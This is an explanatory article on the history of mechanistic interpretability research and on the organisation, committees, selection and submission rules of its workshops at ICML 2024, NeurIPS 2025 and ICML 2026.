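# The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshops at ICML 2024 and NeurIPS 2025

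## Mechanistic interpretability and where its results were published before 2024

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal weights and activations. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts automatically, so developers can measure that a network works well without knowing how it works. Chris Olah, then at the AI company OpenAI, introduced the name in 2020, and for about three years most researchers in the field published their results on blogs, company websites and forums. The field's first dedicated workshop at a large machine learning conference took place in Vienna on 27 July 2024, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A second followed in San Diego on 7 December 2025, at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS).

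### What researchers look for inside a network

When a network processes an input, each of its units, or neurons, computes a number called its activation. Activations change with the input, whereas the weights, which determine how strongly one neuron affects another, stay the same after training.

The field's first worked examples came from InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition network with around 10,000 distinct neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a family of neurons in one of its early layers that respond to curved lines, each at a different orientation. When they generated images to excite one of these neurons as much as possible, the images showed curves, as did the photographs that excited it most. As they rotated those photographs, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation began to fire. Researchers in the field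 call a curve at a given angle a feature, meaning a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. A direction is a particular weighted combination of neurons, and may be a single neuron.

Olah and colleagues then traced the curve neurons' weights back to earlier layers and found that most of the input came from simpler line and curve detectors. Between an early curve detector and a later one of the same orientation, the strong positive weights lie along the shape of a curve, so the later neuron fires when small pieces of curve line up into a longer one. A small set of components that together carry out a behaviour like this is called a circuit. To test this interpretation, they set all the weights by hand to follow the algorithm they thought they had found, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the trained ones. They acknowledged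 that some other, rare stimulus might also activate the trained neurons.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues suspected that the network spreads each feature over many neurons so that it can represent more features than it has neurons, which they called superposition. A layer whose activations form a list of *d* numbers has only *d* directions that are all perpendicular to one another. It can represent many more than *d* features if their directions are only nearly perpendicular, but the features then interfere with one another somewhat. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models. One reason they give is that Lecomte and others showed in 2024 that neurons with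 several unrelated meanings can appear even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

The sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing superposition. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns the activations *h* into a much longer list *z*, with one entry for each feature in the dictionary, and a decoder *D* rebuilds *h* from that list. In the standard version, training minimises

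‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *z*, weighted by λ. This penalty pushes most entries to zero, so only a few features are active for each input, and a researcher can read the texts that activate a given feature and try to name it. Counting the non-zero entries would be a more natural penalty, but the count provides no useful gradient for training. However, penalizing absolute values shrinks entries that should stay large, and much later work has tried to fix this. Barez and colleagues also warn that many of the features these tools extract may play no causal part in what the network does.

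### How machine learning conferences publish papers

In machine learning, conferences fill most of the role that journals have in other sciences. A conference's main track consists of the papers that it reviews and publishes itself. Authors submit by a fixed deadline, several reviewers score each paper, the authors reply, and senior reviewers decide some months later. Accepted papers appear in the conference's proceedings, and hiring committees count them as publications. Reviewing is usually double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. Many conferences use OpenReview, a website that hosts submissions, reviews and discussion, some or all of which may be public.

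A workshop is a one-day meeting attached to a conference, with its own organisers, call for papers and reviewing. Reviewing tends to be quicker and lighter than for the main conference, and a workshop paper counts for less on a CV. Most workshops are non-archival, meaning they do not formally publish the papers they accept, even if anyone can read them on OpenReview. Main tracks generally refuse work that has already appeared in another formal venue, so non-archival status lets researchers present an unfinished result at a workshop, hear objections from specialists, and later submit a fuller version to a main track or journal. Both mechanistic interpretability workshops took submissions through OpenReview.

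### Distill, Anthropic's pages and the forums

The field began in the online journal Distill, where *Zoom In* opened the Circuits thread, a series of nine articles. Distill sent ordinary submissions to external reviewers and also ran some invited content without peer review. For the Circuits thread, anyone could propose an article in an open Slack channel, and previous contributors decided whether to include it. An uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. Distill told readers to treat the contents as early-stage exploratory research and described the format as a cross between a Twitter thread, an academic workshop and a book of essays. It said the format suited the work because a result naturally covered one circuit or one small family of features, which is an odd and rather small subject for a normal machine learning paper.

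The thread's last articles came out in 2021, and the journal stopped publishing in July of that year. Several of the researchers had by then moved to Anthropic, another AI company, which began a successor series, Transformer Circuits, on its own website. The new series studied transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, instead of image networks. It opened in December 2021 with Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). No journal or conference reviewed the work, so the researchers themselves told readers how reliable it was. The notice above *Transformer Circuit Videos* asks viewers to treat the recordings like talks on early results at a research group meeting, and warns that errors are very possible. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) similarly asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's few minutes at a lab meeting, not like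 a mature paper.

Outside the companies, researchers wrote on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in risks from advanced AI, and on its technical sister site, the Alignment Forum. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, say that until mid-2023 most mechanistic interpretability research circulated on those two forums, on the chat services Discord and Slack, or at invite-only meetings such as one at MIT in 2023. The "logit lens", for example, first appeared in a 2020 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. It shows what next word a language model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer, and researchers in the field still use it widely.

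Work published in these places was openly available but very hard to find through the usual searches. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning". They found isolated items from 2010 to 2022 and 23 from 2024. A search for "interpretable machine learning" alone returned 960 for 2024. As they note, the comparison understates the size of the field, because the database does not list blogs and forums and some relevant papers never use the term.

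Mechanistic interpretability papers began appearing at conferences in 2023. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite two from the main track of that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which is on a par with ICML and NeurIPS. Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small network that had learned a form of arithmetic, and tracked the slow internal changes behind an apparently sudden jump in its ability. Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, uses to work out which of two people named in a sentence should come next. Nanda's result had already spread among academic interpretability researchers after a Twitter thread about it went viral. Nanda wrote at the time that fitting it to academic interests and language had been "a bunch of effort", which he made in the hope of drawing academics in. Anthropic still published its main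 sparse autoencoder paper of 2023 on its own site, while a separate group, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, published a peer-reviewed paper on the same technique at ICLR 2024.

### Why some authors avoided formal publication

Part of the reason was a considered dislike of journals. When Distill (2021) announced its hiatus, in a notice Olah and Nick Cammarata helped draft, its editors said that most articles would probably be self-published in the future. Volunteers had spent 50 hours or more improving some early submissions and had burned out. The editors had also stopped believing in the journal's founding idea, that journal publication would make institutions take unusual formats seriously. They had found that it made little difference, because liberal institutions already accepted such formats and conservative ones still did not. In their experience, informal comments from colleagues before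 release were faster and more useful than formal reviews, because authors wanted to keep the process moving and readers were helping someone they knew.

The editors granted that formal review filters out weak papers, gives junior researchers feedback they may not get elsewhere, and can make groups at different institutions engage with each other's criticism. They doubted that journals were an efficient way to get these benefits. Their case is weakest on the third benefit, because researchers who choose the readers of their own drafts will mostly choose people who have read the same work.

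The other reason, specific to people worried about AI risk, was the fear that understanding networks better would help companies build more powerful ones faster than it would help anyone make them safe. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) discussed this fear in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a LessWrong post of April 2023. In a comment under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, another LessWrong post, Chan recalled that the discussion started with H3, a new language-model design that some safety researchers on Twitter saw as a gain in AI capabilities from interpretability work.

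Hobbhahn and Chan thought that the two effects probably rise together, since a tool that gives real insight into a network serves both purposes. They also noted that interpreting concrete networks had so far contributed to very few advances in capability, perhaps only because the tools were still poor. They advised sorting results by risk. Work that could clearly speed up AI development should go first to a few trusted people and organisations, and the rest should be shared widely, including in academic venues, which they thought suited the subject unusually well.

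The people they consulted disagreed. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a large interpretability community that shared its results freely among its members but not with outsiders. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, also on LessWrong, says there are reasons to keep even this kind of research private, but leaves open whether they outweigh the reasons to publish. Nanda opposed secrecy and thought that newcomers worried about the matter far too much. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, replied that it may often be better not to do work that is too risky to publish. In the comments, one reader called Anthropic's transformer papers great but expected that publishing them had been harmful. Another suspected that interpretability researchers wrote too few conference papers and perhaps too many blog posts.

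Nobody seems to have counted how many results people actually held back. The fear also only partly explains the use of blogs, since a LessWrong post is public. Hobbhahn and Chan observed that an average post there has few readers, a high share of whom work on AI safety, so posting could serve as a limited release. But the Distill editors' reasons explain why Anthropic published its long, carefully illustrated papers on the web better than caution does, since anyone could read those papers and many did.

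### Saphra and Wiegreffe's two communities

Meanwhile, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with human language, had been studying the insides of language models and publishing through an ordinary academic channel, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from NLP, date this community's focused work on neural networks to 2016. Its workshop, BlackboxNLP, started in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular at any ACL conference. The ACL's main conference gave the subject its own track in 2020.

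Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the split as an accident of history. When Olah coined the term, machine learning mostly meant image recognition, and interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's answer. Many researchers had come to distrust those maps, and Olah wanted a name that would distinguish the study of circuits from them. The approach was new in computer vision, but Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that when the Circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, their goals and methods continued what NLP researchers were already doing. The newcomers often came from outside NLP, or outside machine learning, and many of them wanted to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. They read the forums, where NLP researchers largely did not know to look.

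Academic researchers began to complain once the newcomers' work reached them. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one 2023 paper ignored a large body of work from the previous five years or so. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to test whether they contain certain information, such as the part of speech of each word. NLP researchers had already learned that, without proper baselines, many probing methods seemed to extract more from random representations than from trained ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that sparse autoencoders have several of the same weaknesses as probes, above all the lack of proof that what they find has any causal role. If that is right, the newcomers had to rediscover known mistakes because they didn't know the older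 literature.

Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by the lead authors' background and networks, not by method, which partly explains why they find two separate communities. Much of their evidence of friction comes from social media posts, and they were writing about events barely two years old. They credit the newcomers with most of the field's new popularity and with advances such as explaining how pairs of components work together, where earlier studies had described components individually. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give much the same account but cite Saphra and Wiegreffe for it, so they add little independent support. Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, wrote in 2026 that the scattered groups had increasingly converged under one name.

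By 2024 the term "mechanistic interpretability" had four meanings, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. The middle column below gives their definitions, and the right-hand column shows how each applies to the same example, a plain probing study by an NLP laboratory.

| Sense of "mechanistic" | What it covers | Does the probing study count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms leading from input to output through the network's internal representations | No, it shows only a correlation |
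| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals, including weights or activations | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community | No |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research on AI, especially on language models | Yes |

Their example of the narrow technical sense is the induction head. Given the sequence "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" because some of its components, called attention heads, search for an earlier "A" while others attend to whatever followed it. Some researchers set an even stricter standard and require an explanation of every step from input to output. The induction head explanation would not meet it, because it leaves out how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how attending to the earlier "B" leads the model to predict "B".

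The cultural senses produce stranger results. In a widely read 2022 glossary, Nanda counted activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes, as mechanistic. Nanda credited the technique to a paper on editing facts stored in a language model, but classed that paper as not mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the technique further back, to two 2020 papers by NLP researchers.

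The organisers of the ICML workshop defined mechanistic interpretability for prospective authors as reverse engineering a network's algorithms into mechanisms that people can understand, "often by examining the weights and activations". Saphra and Wiegreffe read this definition as still implicitly about causes, but too vague about acceptable methods to exclude work that merely examines a model's internals.

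## Who organised the workshops, and how a conference selects them

The organisers could give authors that definition because ICML had accepted their workshop proposal. Anyone may propose a workshop. Several months before a conference, its workshop chairs, a few researchers appointed for the year, invite short proposals and choose among them. The organisers of each accepted workshop then handle everything else, from the call for papers to running the event.

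### What ICML asked for in 2024

ICML (2024) took workshop proposals through OpenReview from 24 January to 15 February 2024 and set 27 March as the decision date. A proposal ran to two pages, excluding references and CVs. The organisers had to explain why the subject would appeal to people at ICML, sketch a timetable, and name the invited speakers, marking which had confirmed. They also had to list similar events at ICML and NeurIPS over the previous year or two.

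The chairs judged proposals on ten criteria. Four concerned the subject: its fit with ICML's papers and past workshops, its likely impact, its novelty, and how clearly the proposal set out its purpose. Two concerned the organisers' expertise and the diversity of organisers and speakers. The other four were whether the workshop had confirmed speakers who covered the topic, room for contributed papers, time for discussion, and a way for people who could not travel to take part.

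Subjects that are new but already connected to ICML's papers do well on such a list, and mechanistic interpretability was probably in that position in early 2024. It had begun to appear in main tracks but had never had its own workshop at a large machine learning conference. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) also argued on its website that industry and academia were working in relatively separate threads, with slightly different notation and terminology, and that a meeting could bring them together.

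### What NeurIPS asked for in 2025

NeurIPS (2025) accepted workshop applications from 14 April to 30 May 2025 and set 4 July for its decisions. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2025*, by three of the five workshop chairs (Gomez Rodriguez, Fung and Papamarkou, 2025), allowed three pages for the plan and two for the organisers. Its criteria overlapped heavily with ICML's but gave more weight to building a community. The chairs also asked what would make a workshop "enticingly different from the hundreds of NeurIPS workshops held previously".

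This was harder for a second edition than for a first. Organisers of a repeated workshop had to report the previous edition's numbers of submissions, acceptances and attendees, but the chairs said that belonging to a series would neither help nor hurt a proposal. They complained that some past proposals had relied on earlier popularity and become less inventive as a result, and they expected each series to bring in organisers who had not run it before.

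The chairs appointed reviewers to write assessments of each proposal, then decided by consensus rather than by adding up scores. Chairs and reviewers could not judge a proposal if any of its organisers came from their own organisation, which for a large corporation included employees anywhere in the world. Chairs could not organise a workshop or give an invited talk at one, and reviewers could not accept an invitation to speak at any workshop they had assessed.

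ICML's 2024 call contained no comparable rules, though its chairs may have applied some privately. One of the three chairs, Becca Roelofs, worked at Google DeepMind, as did Neel Nanda, an organiser of the mechanistic interpretability workshop. Under the NeurIPS rules, Roelofs would have had to stand aside from that workshop's proposal.

NeurIPS also barred organisers from giving talks at their own workshop, though they could introduce it briefly or moderate a panel. At the ICML workshop, Atticus Geiger was both an organiser and a panellist, which ICML's call did not forbid. The NeurIPS chairs also required organisers to say how they would handle conflicts of interest over submitted papers. At a minimum, nobody could help assess a submission from their own organisation.

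Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues also wanted every paper to get three reviews and no reviewer to take on more than three papers. This requires at least as many reviewers as submissions. The ICML edition drew more than 140 papers, so a second workshop of the same size would need at least 140 reviewers. That helps explain why the organisers appealed for volunteers when they opened the call for papers in July 2025, and again in August, when they asked anyone who had written a mechanistic interpretability paper to help.

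The chairs doubted that any workshop needed more than five or six organisers, and they listed large committees as a common problem in past proposals. NeurIPS nevertheless accepted the mechanistic interpretability workshop, which had twelve. A large committee does make it easier to follow the conflict-of-interest rules, because organisers from many institutions are more likely to include someone free to judge any given paper.

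### The odds of acceptance

ICML 2024 and NeurIPS 2025 do not seem to have published how many workshop proposals they received, but NeurIPS published counts for 2024 and 2026. Salim, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops*, reported 204 proposals and 56 acceptances, or 27 per cent. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 proposals, which it called a significant increase on 2025, and accepted 102. In 2025, according to its fact sheet, NeurIPS (2025) ran 55 workshops in San Diego and eight at a second site in Mexico City. If it received between 204 and 477 proposals that year, it accepted between 13 and 31 per cent of them.

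ICML became more selective over the same period. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, Neu and Paquette (2026), that year's two workshop chairs, reported 247 proposals, up from about 150 in 2025. They had 44 places, so they accepted about 18 per cent. They chose the workshops themselves, without outside reviewers. Each proposal was read by one of them, and together they cut the field to about 70 by dropping any with a visible flaw, such as unconfirmed speakers or a committee without clearly defined roles. They thought all 70 would have made great workshops. To get down to 44, they grouped the remaining proposals by topic, compared them side by side and, by their own account, relied partly on personal taste.

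One of the chairs' harder choices was whether to let the same group run a second or third edition of a workshop or give the topic to new people. They decided case by case. They accepted mechanistic interpretability, among other topics, with some of the same organisers. Such an acceptance shows that the chairs thought the subject would interest people at ICML and trusted the team to deliver. It is little evidence of the papers' quality, because the organisers had not yet received any.

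### The two committees

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop site listed seven organisers in 2024, and five of them returned in 2025. The table gives the affiliations and positions that the organisers published. The 2025 entries come from a stored copy of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) site.

| Organiser | ICML 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Research engineer, Google DeepMind | Senior research scientist, Google DeepMind |
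| Fazl Barez | Research fellow, University of Oxford | Senior research fellow, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
| Lawrence Chan | PhD student, UC Berkeley | Researcher, METR |
| Atticus Geiger | Pr(Ai)²R Group | Lead, Pr(Ai)²R Group |
| Kayo Yin | PhD student, UC Berkeley | Third-year PhD student, UC Berkeley |
| Mor Geva | Assistant professor, Tel Aviv University; visiting researcher, Google Research | – |
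| Max Tegmark | Professor, MIT | – |
| Andy Arditi | – | PhD student, Northeastern University |
| Anna Soligo | – | PhD student, Imperial College London |
| Andrew Lee | – | Postdoctoral researcher, Harvard |
| Martin Wattenberg | – | Professor, Harvard; principal research scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Stefan Heimersheim | – | Member of technical staff, FAR.AI |
| Julius Adebayo | – | Founder and researcher, Guide Labs |
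| Sarah Wiegreffe | – | On the NeurIPS list only |
| Jemima Jones | – | Operations lead; on the workshop's list only |
| Matthew Wearden | – | London director, MATS; on the workshop's list only |

Most of the first committee came from universities. Barez, Chan, Yin and Tegmark worked or studied at one full time, and Geva divided her time between Tel Aviv University and Google. Nanda was the only organiser who worked only for a company. Geiger came from the Pr(Ai)²R Group, a small independent interpretability research group.

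Eleven people are listed as organisers of the 2025 workshop both on its own list and in the conference programme. Five were at universities (Barez, Yin, Arditi, Soligo and Lee), and Wattenberg held posts at both Harvard and Google DeepMind. Nanda and Adebayo worked for companies, Adebayo at a start-up that builds interpretable models. The other three were at non-profit or independent bodies: Geiger's group, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, and METR, which tests what advanced AI systems can do. The share from such bodies grew from one in seven in 2024 to three in eleven, partly because Chan had moved from Berkeley to METR.

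Nobody on the committees in either year listed Anthropic or OpenAI as an affiliation, although the field took shape among researchers at those two companies. Google was the only large AI developer represented.

The 2025 committee also had fewer professors, with only Wattenberg among its eleven organisers, compared with two among seven in 2024. It included three PhD students and a postdoctoral researcher. NeurIPS encouraged junior organisers as long as the team had some collective experience of running a complex event, which the five returning members had.

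The lists differ slightly. The NeurIPS programme lists twelve people, including Wiegreffe. She and Saphra wrote the account of the field's two communities, so Wiegreffe's presence is relevant to whether the committee itself brought those communities together. The workshop's own site lists thirteen people. It omits Wiegreffe and adds Jones, who ran operations, and Wearden of MATS, a training programme for people entering AI alignment research. Neither page explains the difference.

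There was a similar mismatch in 2024. ICML's programme entry, Barez, Chan and colleagues' *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, names six organisers and omits Geiger, but Nanda thanked six co-organisers, including Geiger, in the LessWrong announcement. The conference programmes are therefore a poor guide to who did the work, and the workshop's own list is better for 2024. In the same announcement, Nanda called the workshop a lagging indicator that the field was gaining academic legitimacy.

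### Who paid

Neither conference paid for organisers' or speakers' travel. ICML gave each accepted workshop five free full conference registrations to share among organisers and participants. NeurIPS promised "a number" of free tickets, but warned that it would withhold them from any workshop that failed to tell authors its decisions by 22 September. Both conferences helped with broadcasting. ICML paid SlidesLive to stream and record in-person talks, and lent out a limited number of Zoom licences for remote speakers. Attendees in Vienna had to buy a registration for ICML's workshop days, but the workshop charged no extra fee.

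In 2024 the organisers offered $1,750 in prizes, divided into $1,000, $500 and $250, and invited people to apply for a place at an evening social. Both conferences noted that some past workshops had raised outside money to bring in speakers. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 site for the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop lists a sponsor, so the source of the prize money and of any budget for the social is not public. The 2025 organisers included a MATS director and an operations lead, so MATS may have lent staff or money, but nothing on the site confirms it.

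Large companies might want to influence a workshop like this, so it would have been useful to name the funder. The sums were small, though. A first prize of $1,000 is unlikely to have swayed anyone's research, and the free registrations were probably worth more to the students on the committee.

### The calendar, and a third edition in Seoul

The three editions so far followed much the same sequence, at different speeds.

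| | ICML 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Vienna | San Diego | Seoul |
| Conference decides on proposals | 27 March | 4 July | By 6 April |
| Papers due | 29 May | 22 August | 8 May |
| Authors hear the result | 23 June | By 22 September | 12 June |
| Workshop day | 27 July | 7 December | 10 or 11 July |
| Organisers on the conference's page | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| Organisers on the workshop's site | 7 | 13 | 6 |

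The schedule was tight in both years. In 2024 the organisers had four months between ICML's decision and the workshop, and submissions were open for 17 days. ICML had told all its workshops to notify authors by 17 June, but this workshop listed 23 June as its notification date. In 2025 the organisers issued their call for papers nine days after NeurIPS was due to announce the workshops it had chosen.

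The organisers ran much of the 2025 workshop through a public mailing list, where they posted the call for papers, appeals for reviewers, a reminder the day before the deadline and the date of the workshop. On 28 August the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) committee told subscribers that the workshop would take place on Saturday 6 December. Nine days later it corrected this, saying that NeurIPS had moved the workshop to Sunday 7 December. The committee apologised and said it had believed the original day was confirmed.

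Sunday was the last day of the conference, and Nanda, writing for the organisers, pointed out that people in the field would also want to meet before then. To help them arrange this, the committee set up a public directory where researchers going to San Diego could add their names.

In April 2026 the organisers announced the third edition on the same list, in *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026). They again asked for reviewers, and did not yet know which of ICML's two workshop days they would get.

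The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2026) site lists six organisers. Nanda, Lee, Arditi and Soligo had also organised the 2025 workshop, while J Rosser of Oxford and Iván Arcuschin of Poseidon Research were new. Nanda is the only person on all three committees. Four of the six were at universities, and nobody from METR, FAR.AI or Geiger's group remained. ICML's page, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, lists only those two. In their abstract, they cite the more than 600 people who came to the San Diego workshop and promise a programme built around the field's dispute between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches".

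No source explains why the committee halved, but the conferences had been pushing for smaller committees. For 2026, NeurIPS acted on its chairs' earlier doubts by limiting each workshop to eight organisers and each person to two proposals. The first committee, with seven members, would have been within the new limit, but the second had twelve.

The NeurIPS 2026 workshops take place from 11 to 13 December at three sites, and none of them is called Mechanistic Interpretability. It is unknown whether anyone proposed one. Some of the workshops cover related subjects, including *Interpretability as a Science* in Sydney and *Interpretability for Discovery* in Atlanta. In 2025, NeurIPS also accepted CogInterp, a workshop that applied ideas from cognitive science to the internal processes of deep learning models. Its eight organisers placed their subject between tests of a model's behaviour and mechanistic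 interpretability. None of them sat on the mechanistic interpretability workshop's committee.

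## Submission rules, reviewing and acceptance rates

The conference sets a few limits on workshop submissions, mainly on dates and on work published elsewhere. The mechanistic interpretability organisers invited a wide range of work within these limits. Their rules on papers also submitted to other venues differed between editions.

### Length and topics

In 2024 the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop took short papers of up to four pages and long papers of up to eight. In 2025 the organisers raised the longer limit to nine pages. The long-paper limits matched the main-track limits at ICML 2024 and NeurIPS 2025, so authors could send a main-track draft to the workshop without cutting it.

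The 2024 organisers named six kinds of research that they wanted:

- *Techniques:* new methods, tests of existing ones, and benchmarks or tools for judging future ones.
- *Exploratory analysis:* close, qualitative study of a network's parts, inspired by biology. The work on curve neurons in *Zoom In* is of this kind.
- *Decoding superposition:* studies of whether networks really spread features across neurons, and ways to separate them, such as sparse autoencoders.
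- *Applications:* uses of interpretability on practical problems, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.
- *Scaling and automation:* ways to depend less on human labour, which the organisers called slow, subjective and expensive.
- *Basic science:* open questions about what happens inside networks, including whether circuits and features are the right way to think about them at all.

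They also accepted any other work with a convincing argument that it moved the field forward. When Nanda announced the workshop, he added that work did not have to be "traditional" mechanistic interpretability.

Alongside the list, the organisers published eleven sets of discussion questions, several of which took up criticisms of the field. They acknowledged that critics accuse researchers of picking convenient toy tasks. They asked for cases where mechanistic methods beat strong simpler methods in a "fair fight" on a real problem. One such simpler method is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model a little further on new examples. They also asked how to avoid interpretability illusions, which are convincing but false explanations, and pointed to evidence that methods for editing what a model knows often have unintended side effects, especially in larger models. The organisers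 were therefore asking for the kind of baseline that NLP researchers accused the newcomers of neglecting, but they did not make such comparisons a condition of acceptance.

In their July call, the organisers of the 2025 workshop welcomed any submission with a convincing argument that it advanced "our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". This is looser than the 2024 definition, which referred to reverse engineering a network's algorithms. Even a plain probing study could qualify if its authors made the case, since probing examines a network's internal states.

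Such a broad definition made it easy for people outside the original circle to submit. It also gave reviewers little basis for rejecting papers as off-topic, so they had to judge nearly all of them on quality.

### Software, tutorials and negative results

In 2024 the organisers also asked for work that fits badly into an ordinary machine learning paper. They invited rigorous negative results, which show that a method fails or that an expected effect is absent. They asked for open-source software and named four examples, including TransformerLens, Nanda and Joseph Bloom's library for reading and changing a language model's activations. They also invited models and datasets for other researchers to study, such as Pythia, a family of language models released with many snapshots from each stage of training.

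The organisers also welcomed coding tutorials and "distillations", meaning clear explanations of important ideas that earlier authors had explained poorly. Their example was Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The remaining format was the position piece, for which they suggested writing about future uses of interpretability or what a feature is.

This list closely matches what blog-first researchers were already writing. Tutorials, explanations and software had helped many newcomers into the field, but their creators had little to show for it on an academic CV. The organisers credited much of the field's growth to this material.

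Every submission had to be written as a paper in ICML's template, whatever its format. Reviewers were also supposed to judge them all by the same criteria, starting with originality. That is an odd test for a tutorial or an explanation of someone else's idea, and the organisers did not explain how to apply it. The developer of Comgra, a tool for inspecting a network during training, asked beforehand whether a paper about it would suit the workshop. He was told informally that it looked relevant, but that the paper should make researchers in the field want to use the tool, for instance by showing what used to be hard and had become easy.

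The workshop's site doesn't break down accepted papers by format, so it is hard to tell how many authors took up the offer. Three of the five papers that won prizes or honourable mentions have titles that suggest tests or critiques of existing methods, but none is obviously a tutorial, a position piece or a software release.

Authors needed an OpenReview account, and OpenReview could take up to two weeks to approve one for a person without an institutional email address. The organisers told such people to register by 14 May, two days after submissions opened and 15 days before the deadline. An independent researcher who heard of the workshop later than that risked missing the deadline.

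### Papers under review or accepted elsewhere

The 2024 workshop was non-archival, so its organisers accepted papers that were under review elsewhere, and papers that authors had presented or would present at another non-archival workshop. They refused only work that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already published or accepted, including papers just accepted for ICML's main track. Results that had appeared only on LessWrong or a company's website were still eligible.

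In August 2025 the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop committee told its mailing list that papers under review for NeurIPS were welcome. It did not mention papers already accepted by a conference, but Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues had covered these in their guidance for all NeurIPS workshops. They wrote that workshops were not a venue for work already published at other machine learning conferences, and that work presented at the main conference should not appear in a workshop, even as part of an invited talk. Organisers had to make this clear in their calls.

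Under these rules, a paper under review at both the workshop and the NeurIPS main track could be eligible for the workshop when submitted and ineligible a month later, if the main track accepted it. NeurIPS announced its main-track decisions in September, shortly before workshops had to announce theirs. Neither the conference nor the workshop seems to have reported how many authors withdrew for this reason, or how strictly anyone checked eligibility.

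For the 2026 edition, back at ICML, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop organisers instead invited work at any stage, explicitly including papers that ICML had already accepted for its main conference.

| Status of the paper | ICML 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Under review at a conference | Yes | Yes, including NeurIPS | Yes, including NeurIPS |
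| Presented at another non-archival workshop | Yes | Not mentioned in the organisers' emails | Not mentioned in the organisers' email |
| Accepted by the same conference's main track | No | No, under the conference's rules | Yes |

The NeurIPS chairs made their rule because they saw workshops as informal places to discuss work in progress, and a finished paper already in the main programme takes a poster board from someone who needs comments. The case for the 2026 rule is that specialists want to see the best work on their subject in one place. At a conference with thousands of main-track posters, the few hundred people with the most to say about a paper on circuits can easily miss it.

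The choice also affects what readers can infer from a paper's acceptance to the workshop. Under the 2024 and 2025 rules, they could assume that no main track had accepted the paper by the time it entered the workshop, though one might do so later. In 2026 the workshop could accept both early drafts and papers that had already passed a harder review, and its decision added little information about the latter.

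Other workshops had different publication terms. NeurReps' *Call for Papers NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Symmetry, Geometry and Neural Representations* (2025) offered a track for four-page abstracts and another for papers of up to nine pages, which would appear in formal proceedings. A proceedings paper counted as a publication but could not be submitted to a main track later. Long papers at the 2025 mechanistic interpretability workshop also had a nine-page limit.

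BlackboxNLP, the older workshop from the NLP interpretability community, also had two submission routes. Its *Call for Papers* (2025) invited archival papers, which were reviewed double-blind, and two-page non-archival abstracts, which the organisers selected without hiding authors' names. It listed mechanistic interpretability among its topics. A researcher studying a language model's circuits could therefore publish an archival paper there or present a non-archival one at the newer workshop and still submit it to a main conference track.

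### How reviewers judged the papers

Reviewing in 2024 was double-blind. The organisers asked reviewers to judge originality and novelty, technical strength, and relevance to the workshop's topics. The criteria did not mention clarity or code release.

Anonymous review works less well in a field where people publish informally first. The organisers had no rule against posting a draft online before review, and many likely authors routinely posted results on forums. A reviewer who followed LessWrong closely might recognise a submission from its first paragraph. Main tracks have the same problem with preprints, but it is worse in a small community where most active people read the same few sites.

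Appendices could be any length, and reviewers did not have to read them. This is common practice, but it matters more for interpretability than for some other subjects. A four-page paper may show three texts on which a feature is active and leave a hundred others to the appendix. A careful reader most needs to know whether the three are typical or were picked for effect, and the evidence for that is in the appendix, which reviewers could skip.

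The 2024 organisers did not state how many reviews each paper would get. In 2025, the NeurIPS chairs' target was three reviews per paper and three papers per reviewer, so the workshop's 320 submissions required 960 reviews and at least 320 reviewers.

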